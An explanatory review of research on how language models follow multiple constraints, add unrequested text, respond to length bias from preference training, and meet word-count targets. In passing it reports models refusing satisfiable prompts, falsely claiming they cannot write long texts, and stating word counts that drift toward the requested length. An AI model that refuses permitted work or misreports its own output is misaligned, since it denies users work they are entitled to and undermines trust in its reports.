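Models almost always meet a simple count or list requirement when it is the only constraint, so they can evidently count a few sentences and lay out a list. But across all prompts, they hit exact word counts at most 15% of the time, even though the targets were only 40 to 60 words.

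The table only partly supports the distinction between requirements met once and requirements that must hold throughout. Models usually include required words, and the rule with the lowest rate covers every word. But the two rules with the highest rates are bans, which must also hold throughout. Bans seem to be harder to follow when ordinary writing would break them more often. A short essay on renewable energy is unlikely to contain one particular forbidden word, and it doesn't need digits. But a fairly common letter appears in almost every sentence, and most texts repeat "the" within a line or two.

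Real slips under the letter ban also differ greatly from the small constant risk in the illustration, which would make the first slip about equally likely anywhere in the answer. In 70.6% of the 4,022 failed attempts to avoid the letter that Vasileva examined, the first slip came in the first fifth of the text. In many of these answers, the rule probably never had any effect. Rana found something similar inside Qwen2.5. When the banned word was the natural answer to a question, the ban lowered its probability by 0.90 on average if the model obeyed and by only 0.19 if it didn't.

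Vasileva also wrote prompts that no answer could satisfy, to see which rule the models would break. When a required word contained a forbidden letter, the models nearly always used the word anyway. When one rule required digits and another banned them, the models nearly always obeyed the ban. Each type had only a few prompts, but the second result also suggests that a rule covering the whole answer can be easy to follow if it asks for something simple.

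### Partial credit and full compliance

The programs also gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. A 48-word answer fails a 50-word target but earns about 0.96. Vasileva subtracted each constraint's pass rate from its average partial credit and called the difference the comprehension-maintenance gap. The idea is that a model that nearly complies has understood the rule but failed to maintain it. For "never repeat a word", partial credit averaged 78.6% and the pass rate was 28.4%, a gap of 50 points. For returning a required JSON structure, the gap was 0.2 points, because an answer either had the structure or didn't.

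(The body of the paper describes the rule with the 50-point gap as "counting words". Its tables and appendix define that rule, W1, as the ban on repeated words, and list the exact word count separately as S1.)

Pass rates fell faster for constraints with a wider gap as Vasileva added other constraints. Over the 36 constraints, the correlation between the gap and the slope of the pass rate was −0.584 (95% confidence interval −0.767 to −0.302), where a more negative slope means a steeper fall. The gap accounted for only about a third of the variation in slope, and a constraint's difficulty alone predicted the decline almost as well (0.566).

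The gap also may not measure comprehension. A text written without knowledge of the rule would still consist mostly of words used only once, and so would earn substantial partial credit. On the impossible prompts, answers earned 98% partial credit for avoiding the letter but passed only 33% of the time. Part of the correlation may also result from how Vasileva calculated the gap, which was from pass rates over all prompts. A constraint that declines quickly has a lower overall pass rate and so generally a wider gap.

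The letter ban is a clear exception. Its gap is among the widest, but its pass rate hardly fell, from 47% when it was the only constraint to 45% with eight or more constraints. A wide gap may mainly show that an answer can break the rule in many places, and such rules don't always get harder to follow when other constraints are added.

### Why all eight constraints rarely hold at once

Averaged over the 15 models, the share of individual constraints satisfied on prompts with k constraints closely follows

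72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added constraint lowers the rate to 92.2% of what it was. For eight constraints, the formula gives 41%, and the measured rate was 40.7%. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

The task-level pass rate falls much faster. With eight constraints, the models satisfied all of them on only 5.7% of prompts. Most of this drop occurs because the chances of meeting each constraint multiply. Even if the individual rate had stayed at 72%, the models would have met eight independent constraints together only about 7% of the time.

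But multiplying the measured rate of 0.407 by itself eight times gives 0.08%, roughly 75 times less than the 5.7% that Vasileva observed. One reason is that the average hides large differences between models:

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Meets all constraints on under half of prompts from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 constraints |
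| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 |

GPT-5.5's rate to the eighth power is 17%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's is practically zero. The eighth powers of all 15 models' rates average about 1.5%, mostly because of GPT-5.5.

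The rest of the difference comes from failures that cluster in the same answers. A model that refused half of all prompts and satisfied each constraint 80% of the time on the others would have an average rate of 40%, but it would pass 0.5 × 0.8⁸, or 8%, of prompts with eight constraints. Some of the models in the test refused often. Others left out the tags meant to mark the final answer, so the programs graded their working along with it, which could make every constraint fail together.

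Vasileva nevertheless describes failures as nearly independent. The average correlation between the failures of two constraints was 0.067, where 0 means no relationship. The pairs with high correlations depended on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences also fails a rule that the first letters of its sentences must spell a given word. The two findings are compatible. The 0.067 is based on medians across the models, so a few models that fail every constraint at once barely affect it. Eight constraints also form 28 pairs, so even weak correlations add up.

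Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) offer a different explanation in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*. They tested up to ten instructions at a time and attribute much of the decline to tension and conflict between the instructions. Vasileva's test was unlikely to detect this because a program removed incompatible combinations before testing, including about 98% of the candidates with twelve constraints. Users don't check their rules for conflicts, so outside such a test, conflict probably adds to the compounding.

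Compounding also appears in other tests where the rules are compatible. Harada and colleagues gave ten models the same 216 writing tasks, with one to ten instructions each. As instructions were added, the share of answers that followed every instruction fell steadily, while the pass rate for individual instructions stayed fairly stable. In one comparison, 57% of answers to prompts with five instructions passed when programs checked them, but only 21% passed with ten. When GPT-4o judged the same two groups, it passed 82% and 66%, so an LLM judge can miss much of the decline.

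The number of constraints a model can handle depends on which constraints they are, so none of these results sets a fixed limit for a given model. To keep the constraints uniform, Kutomanov used only one kind of rule, replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. In Vasileva's test, 12 of the 15 models failed on most prompts once there were three mixed constraints.

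### Constraints added during a conversation

Xu and colleagues found the same compounding in conversations, but without the decline in individual rates. These are the averages for their 14 models on the program-checked tasks of ComplexIF:

| Constraints in the task | Individual constraints satisfied | Tasks with every constraint satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 20.5% |
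| 3 | 37.6% | 12.5% |

By Vasileva's formula, moving from one to three constraints should lower the individual rate by 15%, but here it rose slightly. Task selection may explain this, since Xu and colleagues discarded any task that a strong model never solved. That filter removes more of the hard combinations as the number of constraints grows, which could hide a modest decline. The tasks also had only one to three constraints, whereas most of the fall in Vasileva's test came at higher numbers.

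As in Vasileva's test, answers met all their constraints more often than they would if each constraint were met independently. The difference averaged 3 points with two constraints and 6 points with three, which Xu and colleagues attribute to some tasks making every constraint harder to meet. Stronger models had higher pass rates with one constraint, but most didn't keep a larger share of that rate as constraints were added. With three constraints, the Claude and open-weight models all passed about a third as often as with one, while the two Gemini models passed about half as often.

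In conversations of four to ten user messages, length had no detectable effect on how often models followed the rules. Models obeyed a rule from the opening message as often as one given just before the final answer, so forgetting doesn't explain these failures. Forgetting may matter in longer conversations. In one study that Kutomanov reviews, accuracy fell over 50 turns by more than 11% on a single constraint and by more than 38% on several at once.

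### Planning, correcting and trying again

If models fail mainly because they have some chance of missing each constraint, then organizing the work better should help little, and extra attempts should help somewhat. Vasileva tested this in three experiments, each on three models.

In the first, the prompt told the model to write a plan before the answer. This made no difference. The individual rates followed 90.2% × 0.952^(k−1) with a plan and 93.0% × 0.948^(k−1) without one, on the same token budget. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus always wrote the plan, so the result doesn't come from models ignoring the request. (DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote it only 56% of the time.)

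In the second, the model got its own answer back with a request to check and revise it. The task-level pass rate rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of the three, by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, and not at all for Claude 4.7 Opus. Elder and colleagues also corrected answers afterwards and got small gains of up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten.

The third experiment gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt satisfied every constraint. If each attempt has an independent chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, so a 20% pass rate would rise to 67%. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, compared with the 51 to 54 expected from independent attempts. The five answers nearly always differed in wording but tended to fail on the same prompts. Anyone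 who uses this method also needs a program to pick out the successful attempt.

Correction and retries each let a model handle one or two more constraints before its task-level pass rate dropped below half. A larger output budget also raised the number DeepSeek V4 Pro could handle from three to five.

### What lowered the scores

In the main test, most models had 4,096 tokens for their working and answer together, and some ran out before finishing. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth with this limit and second with the 16,384 tokens that Vasileva used for its final score. Other models that reason at length might also have moved up with more tokens. The steep declines of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 may therefore be due more to the token limit and the missing tags than to difficulty combining rules.

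Refusals are a second complication. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, while the Llama models and Grok 4.1 refused fewer than 1%. On the letter ban, refusals accounted for about 90% of the two GPT models' failures, because an explanation of why the task is impossible usually contains the forbidden letter.

The programs failed some correct answers because they couldn't read the way a model had numbered its list. They also passed answers they should have failed. Of the answers that passed the rule on code blocks, 82% contained empty blocks.

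Vasileva left out semantic constraints. The judged requirements in ComplexIF suggest that semantic constraints compound too. Models met every requirement on 75.7% of tasks with one to three requirements but on only 28.3% of those with 15 to 20, even though they met between 84% and 93% of individual requirements regardless of how many a task had.

An audit of an earlier version of Vasileva's test, with 30 constraints, also found 3,721 failures in which a model had followed the rule and then broken it in a comment about having followed it, such as a note that the text avoids the letter "j". Such comments caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on the letter ban. Vasileva later added tags around the final answer to keep them out of the score.

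## Why models add text nobody asked for

Models add several kinds of extra content, including comments such as "this text avoids the letter *j*". Most cause trouble only when the user has set a length, language or formatting requirement. An added sentence can't remove a keyword the answer already contains, but it can push the answer over a word limit or put English into a Spanish reply.

| Kind | Example | Form constraint it breaks |
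| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction | "Sure! Here is the data you wanted:" | Return only JSON |
| Restated question | "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter" | Answer in one word |
| Caveat | "Please check this with a professional" | At most a given number of words |
| Explanation | A command, then a paragraph on how it works | Return only the command |
| Translation | "*Buenos días* (good morning)" | Write only in Spanish |
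| Closing offer | "Would you like a shorter version?" | End with a given phrase |

### How much models add

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, January 2026) introduced YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts that need only a very short answer. Sixty are unclear or nearly empty messages, such as "help" or "42", that call for just a brief question or acknowledgment. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command.

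For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer they considered correct, clear and sufficient. The excess in a model's answer, in characters, is

max(0, length of the model's answer − length of the shortest answer)

The shortest answer to a question about the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0". One sample answer also gives the Fahrenheit value and a remark about air pressure. It is 147 characters long, an excess of 146 over the shortest answer. The researchers took each model's median excess in each of three categories, then averaged the three medians.

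| Model | Unclear messages | Facts | Code | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 139 | 59 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| Grok 4 | 129 | 248 | 2 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 284 | 130 | 442 | 285 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 196 | 1,033 | 540 |
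| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

An excess of about 45 characters on a factual question is very little. "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." is 43 characters longer than "Jupiter", so GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 typically answered in one full sentence. Their excess came mostly from the unclear messages. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, responded to the message "42" by discussing molybdenum, rainbows, Jackie Robinson's shirt number and Spider-Man.

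GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the table, has the best average of the 76 entries, and GLM-4.5, from 2025, has the worst. Across the 57 models with a known release date, newer ones tended to add more unrequested text, but the correlation was only 0.21. Release date accounts for about 4% of the variation, and with 57 models a correlation that small could easily be chance. The GLM family showed the opposite pattern, with GLM-4.7 adding far less than GLM-4.5. None of the models is newer than 2025.

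### How many failures the extra lines cause

YapBench's prompts don't forbid extra text, so its scores measure how much text models tend to add rather than how often they violate instructions. Comparing IFEval's strict and loose scores gives a rough idea of how many violations the extra text causes.

The loose score that Zhou and colleagues use also passes answers that comply only after a program removes their asterisks, first line or last line. The program chooses these edits separately for each constraint, so an answer can pass one constraint with its first line and another without it, even if no single version satisfies both.

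Ye and colleagues report both scores for six model configurations before they trained them further:

| Model | Prompts failed, strict | Prompts failed, loose | Share of failures that vanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 25.5% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 38.5% | 32.4% | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 15.9% | 13.1% | 17% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.6% | 14.1% | 20% |
| Qwen3 14B with reasoning | 13.1% | 10.4% | 21% |
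| Qwen3 14B | 13.9% | 10.9% | 21% |

In Zhou and colleagues' original test in 2023, the share was 10% for GPT-4 and 7% for PaLM 2 S.

These shares include some repairs unrelated to extra content, and they leave out longer additions. When a YapBench prompt asked for a single Git command, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned it with a heading, an explanation, sample output and several variations. Deleting two lines would leave most of that in place.

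Single opening and closing lines therefore explain at most about a fifth of these models' failures on IFEval, and the share explained by all extra text is unknown. Ye and colleagues don't report loose scores for their own test, so their explanation that models add text to sound natural remains a conjecture.

### How preference training lengthens answers

A better-supported explanation is length bias, the tendency of raters to favor longer answers. Length can gain influence at every step of preference training. Developers first collect comparisons between answers. They then train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting which ones people would choose. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score highly.

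Raters' own bias toward longer answers can be small. In the dataset examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), Fradkin, Si and Zervas analyzed 128,317 votes from 2024 and 2025 on Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers. Users valued accuracy most and differed in how long they liked answers to be.

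Even a modest average preference for length can have a large effect. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry rule, in which the difference between two scores determines the probability that people choose one answer over the other:

P(A beats B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose, for illustration, that people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. Its score must then be higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. The final step maximizes the score minus a penalty, with weight λ, for drifting away from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the ideal result of that step:

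new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(R/λ)

With λ = 0.04, a score advantage of 0.405 multiplies the longer answer's relative probability by exp(0.405/0.04), or about 25,000. A 60% preference among raters would become a near certainty that the model gives the longer answer. Real training stops well short of this, but it still makes longer answers more likely.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on Llama 7B models, using that value of λ and three sets of comparisons. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to general questions, Stack has upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD has conversations with artificially generated preferences.

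| Measurement | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins over starting model, usual reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins over starting model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

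The researchers calculated the fourth row by comparing answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, answers of the same length hardly improved, so nearly all of the higher score came from writing more. For the last row, they replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. These models won about as often as normally trained ones.

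The datasets favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores depended heavily on length. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, the correlation disappeared. The reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so it had apparently learned little except length.

The added text isn't necessarily all padding. Language models acting as raters decided the wins, and they didn't simply pick longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting discouraged repetition and pushed the model towards more descriptive text.

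Reward models may also favor features other than length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among them. This could help explain why models write cheerful introductions, which add little length.

### Whether the bias persists

Reward models' preference for long answers has changed since 2023. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171) and a wordy correct one (477). An ideal reward model would prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often. An older model based on DeBERTa favored the wordy answers, but several newer ones penalized them, sometimes so strongly that they preferred a short wrong answer to a long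 right one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and evidently overcorrected.

Developers also use LLM judges to compare answers, and these judges are still strongly biased toward longer ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.3 places better on single questions and up to 3 places better in conversations. Training that optimizes only for quality can also lengthen answers. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports that Qwen3 4B wrote substantially longer answers after such training than after training that also controlled length.

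The bias persisted in 2026, but a given model may no longer have it. This may be one reason YapBench found such large differences between models from the same year.

### Length limits in 2024

In 2024, many leading models often exceeded the length limit set in a prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* added a maximum number of words to 802 prompts from AlpacaEval, a common test of answer quality, to create AlpacaEval-LI. Each limit was the length of the shortest of three answers to the original prompt, one each from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. The paper also introduced the 240-prompt MT-Bench-LI, built in a similar way from another test.

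| Model | Over the limit, AlpacaEval-LI | Over the limit, MT-Bench-LI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 7% | 20% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10% | 20% |
| Mistral Large | 18% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49% | 44% |

The smallest model stayed within the limits most often, so the failures weren't due to a lack of general ability. These models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

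Only three of AlpacaEval's 805 original prompts stated a length. If the comparisons used to train the models were similar, longer answers rarely lost for breaking a limit, which may explain why limits had so little effect.

The researchers' remedy was to supply such cases. Suppose that raters preferred a 120-word answer to an 80-word one. The method makes two new training examples from this pair:

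1. It adds a limit of 130 words to the prompt. Both answers comply, so the 120-word answer still wins.
2. It adds a limit drawn at random from between 80 and 120 words. The longer answer now breaks the rule, so the 80-word answer wins.

If raters had preferred the shorter answer, it would win in both examples. The researchers made 5,954 such examples from 3,200 ordinary comparisons and trained on both sets together.

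After ordinary preference training, a Llama 2 70B base model exceeded the length limit on 66% of AlpacaEval-LI prompts. Adding a general penalty on length reduced this to 45%, and training on the new examples reduced it to 7%. When the researchers cut the limits to a tenth of their original size, the model with ordinary training exceeded nearly all of them, while the one trained on the new examples still exceeded fewer than 10%. The penalty makes answers shorter on average, but only the new examples taught the model to adjust to the limit in the prompt.

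Preference training doesn't always make answers longer. Training the chat version of Llama 2 70B on the same ordinary comparisons shortened its answers from 162 words to 135 and cut its violations from 28% to 15%. The effect evidently depends on how the model answered before this training, as well as on the raters.

### Other explanations

Models may also copy the habit from the sample answers used in instruction tuning. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, answers already averaged 59 to 203 tokens before preference training, so preference training added to an existing style. YapBench results also hint at this, since four Llama models, from the 8B version of Llama 3.1 to the much larger Llama 4 Maverick, have nearly the same average excess, between 313 and 351 characters. A shared training recipe would explain this similarity better than ability would, but that recipe could include preference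 training too. The excess varies more across the sizes of GPT-4.1, from 76 to 168 characters.

Models can copy the form of examples in the prompt. In Ye and colleagues' test, answers met every constraint most often when the prompt included three solved examples. The sample answers they published contain no greeting or closing offer. But the examples also show what the constraints mean, so the improvement can't all come from cutting extra text.

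Another possibility is that most users want the additional text. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Length was the strongest of the 12 features they measured. An answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt received 5.6 more points, and people considered longer answers more factual and informative. In written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, while 7% asked for a shorter one. (The program that searched the comments found only about a fifth of such requests, so both shares are probably too low.)

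The median answer in that study had only 57 words, and many people might reasonably want more. Answers in the Arena data from 2024 and 2025 averaged about 800 tokens, so a preference for more detail in 2023 doesn't show that people want current answers to be longer.

Quality and length are hard to separate because careful answers are often longer. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better of two outputs was also the longer in 99.3% of cases. People chose the better output 66.9% of the time, but they may have preferred it for either its quality or its length.

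*Remembered as Brief* (2026) shows that when models are told the user prefers short answers, they remove mostly dispensable material but also some that matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro cut its median answer from 530 words to 152. The share of decision-critical items it included fell from 96% to 89%, and the share of optional items from 61% to 37%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cut its answers from 478 words to 84, and its share of critical items fell from 88% to 70%.

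Usefulness explains why a model would add detail by default, but not why it would introduce a JSON object or add text the user has ruled out. In those cases, a habit that suits most prompts seems to carry over to prompts where it does harm. One example from YapBench fits this reading. DeepSeek V3.2 was given only the message "1". Its reasoning mentioned asking for clarification, but its answer gave facts about the number instead. The stated reason was that "the instruction is to be helpful", although the researchers had given it no such instruction. However, a model's reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why it produced an answer.

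Uncertainty may also lead models to add text. Borisov and colleagues cite Zhang, Das and Zhang, who found in 2025 that models used more words when they were less certain, and that their wordy answers were often less accurate.

### Getting models to write less

A simple instruction can remove much of the extra text. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) asked three small models for complete answers of about 200 words. Across 330 questions, this reduced the number of tokens by 45%, with reductions ranging from 18% for Mistral 7B to 68% for Qwen2.5 3B. An LLM judge's average rating fell from 8.42 to 8.07 out of 10, and the share of answers it considered incomplete rose from 15% to 22%. However, the judge tended to report too much missing information, and human readers agreed poorly with it on this.

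The researchers also tried raising the probability of the end token as an answer grew longer. Used alone, this cut off 59% of answers in the middle of a sentence or structure. They then raised the probability only where a sentence, bracket or block of code had closed, and combined this with the instruction. The combination reduced tokens by 48% and cut off no answers, but the answers were only slightly shorter than with the instruction alone.

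Training can have side effects that prompting may avoid. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the training of Llama 3.2 3B, its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Neither side effect occurred in the same training without the penalty. Ye and colleagues trained models by rewarding them for satisfying constraints, which had a more useful effect on Llama 3.1 8B. The share of its IFEval failures that disappeared under loose scoring fell from 13% to 5%, which suggests that it wrote fewer stray opening and closing lines. The share didn't fall for Qwen3 14B with reasoning.

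A fixed target can also make a short answer longer. With Alyosify and colleagues' full method, Mistral 7B's answer to a mathematics question grew from 183 tokens to 260.

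## Length: counting and planning

To write an answer of a set length, a model has to track how much it has written, choose content that fits, and stop in time. A person writing a 500-word essay can plan with an outline, check the word count in a word processor, and trim the ending afterwards. A model ordinarily has to do all three tasks while generating one token at a time, and it can't go back and trim.

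A failure in any of these abilities could make an answer the wrong length. Most tests measure only the final length, so finding out which one failed requires other experiments.

### Tokens and words

Keeping track of length is difficult partly because models write in tokens while people set limits in words. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average token for Claude 3.5 Haiku is about four characters, a little shorter than a typical English word. Everyday English needs only slightly more tokens than it has words, but a passage full of chemical names may need several tokens for each word. The model receives each token as a number that doesn't show how many letters the token has or whether it begins a new word, so it has to learn these facts in training.

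Even so, models sometimes follow word targets more closely than token targets. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to summarize US government reports in 100 to 400 words or in 100 to 400 tokens. It missed the word targets by an average of 33 words and the token targets by an average of 109 tokens. Two Qwen3 models did slightly better with tokens. Llama may have learned more about words because people often mention word counts in writing and rarely mention token counts.

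### Exact lengths, maximums and minimums

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for 16 to 8,192 words, or characters in Chinese. Its 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, included questions, articles to summarize, reasoning problems and creative writing. It combined each task with ten lengths, each double the one before, and three kinds of limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), for a total of 10,800 prompts.

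They measured each answer's length deviation (LD):

LD = (length written − length requested) / length requested

For "equal to" prompts, they converted the deviation into a length score (LS) between 0 and 100:

- LS = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the answer is too short
- LS = 100 × e^(−2 × LD) otherwise

Suppose a prompt asks for exactly 128 words. An answer of 112 words is 16 words too short, a deviation of −16/128 = −0.125, and scores 100 × e^(−0.625) ≈ 54. An answer of 144 words is 16 words too long and scores 100 × e^(−0.25) ≈ 78. The researchers penalized short answers more heavily because a user can delete surplus words. A score of 54 is partial credit and doesn't mean that 54% of answers had the right length.

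| Model | Equal to | At most | At least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.7 | 85.9 | 63.0 |

Of the 26 models, 19 scored above 90 when the prompt set a maximum length, and six did when it set a minimum. When the prompt asked for an exact length, no model scored above 90 and 23 scored below 60. On these "equal to" prompts, 17 models missed the requested length by between 20% and 40% on average.

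A maximum is easy partly because a model can satisfy it by writing less. Half of LIFEBench's maximums were also 512 words or more, which many ordinary answers never reach. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded nearly half of its limits in the 2024 test, but those limits were much tighter. With a minimum of 2,048 words, by contrast, a model that normally writes 300 will fall short even if it never miscounts.

Models scored lower on exact-length requests as the targets grew. For targets of up to 128 words, o3-mini scored above 80 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70. Between 256 and 2,048 words, Gemini's score dropped from 81 to 37, while o3-mini's stayed above 70. At 4,096 words and beyond, no model consistently scored above 40.

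Models also did worse when the prompt contained a long text. 19 of the 26 models scored lowest on summaries, where the articles were at least 10,000 words long. Zhang and colleagues then cut some of these articles to different lengths and asked the models to continue them. With longer inputs, 21 models followed the length instruction less well. A reliable count of the answer's length wouldn't depend on how much text came before it, so whatever the models use to judge length is easily disturbed.

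### Very long answers

Besides miscounting, models may stop early or refuse when asked for very long answers. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened much more often when they asked for more than 4,096 words, and that models sometimes falsely claimed they couldn't do the task. At 8,192 words, more than 10% of answers on average ended early or were refusals. The researchers also saw refusals from a base model, which has only been pretrained, so safety training can't be the only cause.

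In a further test, the researchers asked each model for at least 32,768 words, or about as many as its output limit allowed if that was fewer. Even in the longest tenth of each model's answers, only seven models met the request, all from the Claude and Qwen families. Most of the others stopped far below the output limit their developers advertise, so the limit doesn't explain their short answers.

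A shortage of long examples in training may be one cause. LIFEBench tested two LongWriter models, which their developers had trained to produce long texts. At 8,192 words, they scored 22 and 32 points higher than the models they were built from. But across all lengths, the one based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.9 on exact targets, compared with 38.1 for the original, so learning to write more had not made it better at hitting targets overall.

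Reasoning models can check a draft before answering. Zhang and colleagues examined the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for targets of 16, 1,024 and 8,192 words. The model wrote a draft and counted its words. If the count was wrong, it revised the draft or started again. This helped somewhat with short targets and failed with long ones. Counting a draft word by word takes at least as many tokens as writing it, so the method takes a lot of computation for long texts.

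These results are out of date, since every model in LIFEBench dates from 2025 or earlier. Current models may do much better when asked for several thousand words, but the 2026 tests of leading models mostly cover short texts.

### Short counts in 2026

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested very short exact lengths. They gave models 100 simple questions to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and a program counted the words by splitting each answer at its spaces. When the prompt said "Answer using exactly N words", 11 models averaged 49.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate, at 82%. GPT-5.5 reached 63% with reasoning off, and Mistral Small had the lowest rate, at 25%. (The researchers left out two Gemini models whose recorded answers were about three words long whatever the target, possibly because of a fault in how they collected them.)

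The average error was 0.7 words, and since about half of the answers had no error, the rest were typically off by one or two words. Six of the models also answered the questions with a limit of 8 to 12 words, and 89% of those answers complied, compared with 47% when the same models were asked for an exact number of words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 58% with exact counts to 100% with the range. For answers this short, models are good at approximating a length but often miss an exact count.

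Compliance also depended on how the prompt expressed the rule:

| Instruction | Answers with the right count |
| --- | --- |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |
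| "Use no word count except N" | 18.7% |

(The last figure comes from a second run, in which the plain instruction scored 49.2%.)

Negative wording can't be the whole explanation, because two of the negative instructions did about as well as the plain one. A positive sentence with the number at the end, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", also did badly. Nine models followed it 37% of the time, compared with 55% for the plain instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81% on the plain instruction and 36% on this sentence, but 83% on "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

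People didn't find these instructions especially unclear. All five annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" demands an exact count, but this wording lowered compliance by 12 points. GPT-5.5 once correctly answered a question about gold with the five-word sentence "Gold's chemical symbol is Au." When the prompt said to use no word count except 5, it answered "Au".

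A model's ability to count to five presumably doesn't change with the phrasing of the request, so at least some failures on exact lengths must come from how the model interprets or weighs the instruction. A test with a single phrasing will mix these failures with counting errors. Phrasing also affects compliance with content constraints. When Zhan and colleagues required a keyword exactly once, six models complied 77% of the time with a positive instruction and 44% with one that began with "avoid".

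### Whether models know how much they have written

In LIFEBench, Zhang and colleagues had each model add a word count to the end of its answer. When the target was short, the models they show wrote more words than requested but reported fewer than they had written. When the target was long, the models wrote fewer words than requested but reported more than they had written. In both cases, the reported count erred toward the requested length. GLM-4 9B reported the requested number even when its answer was a very different length.

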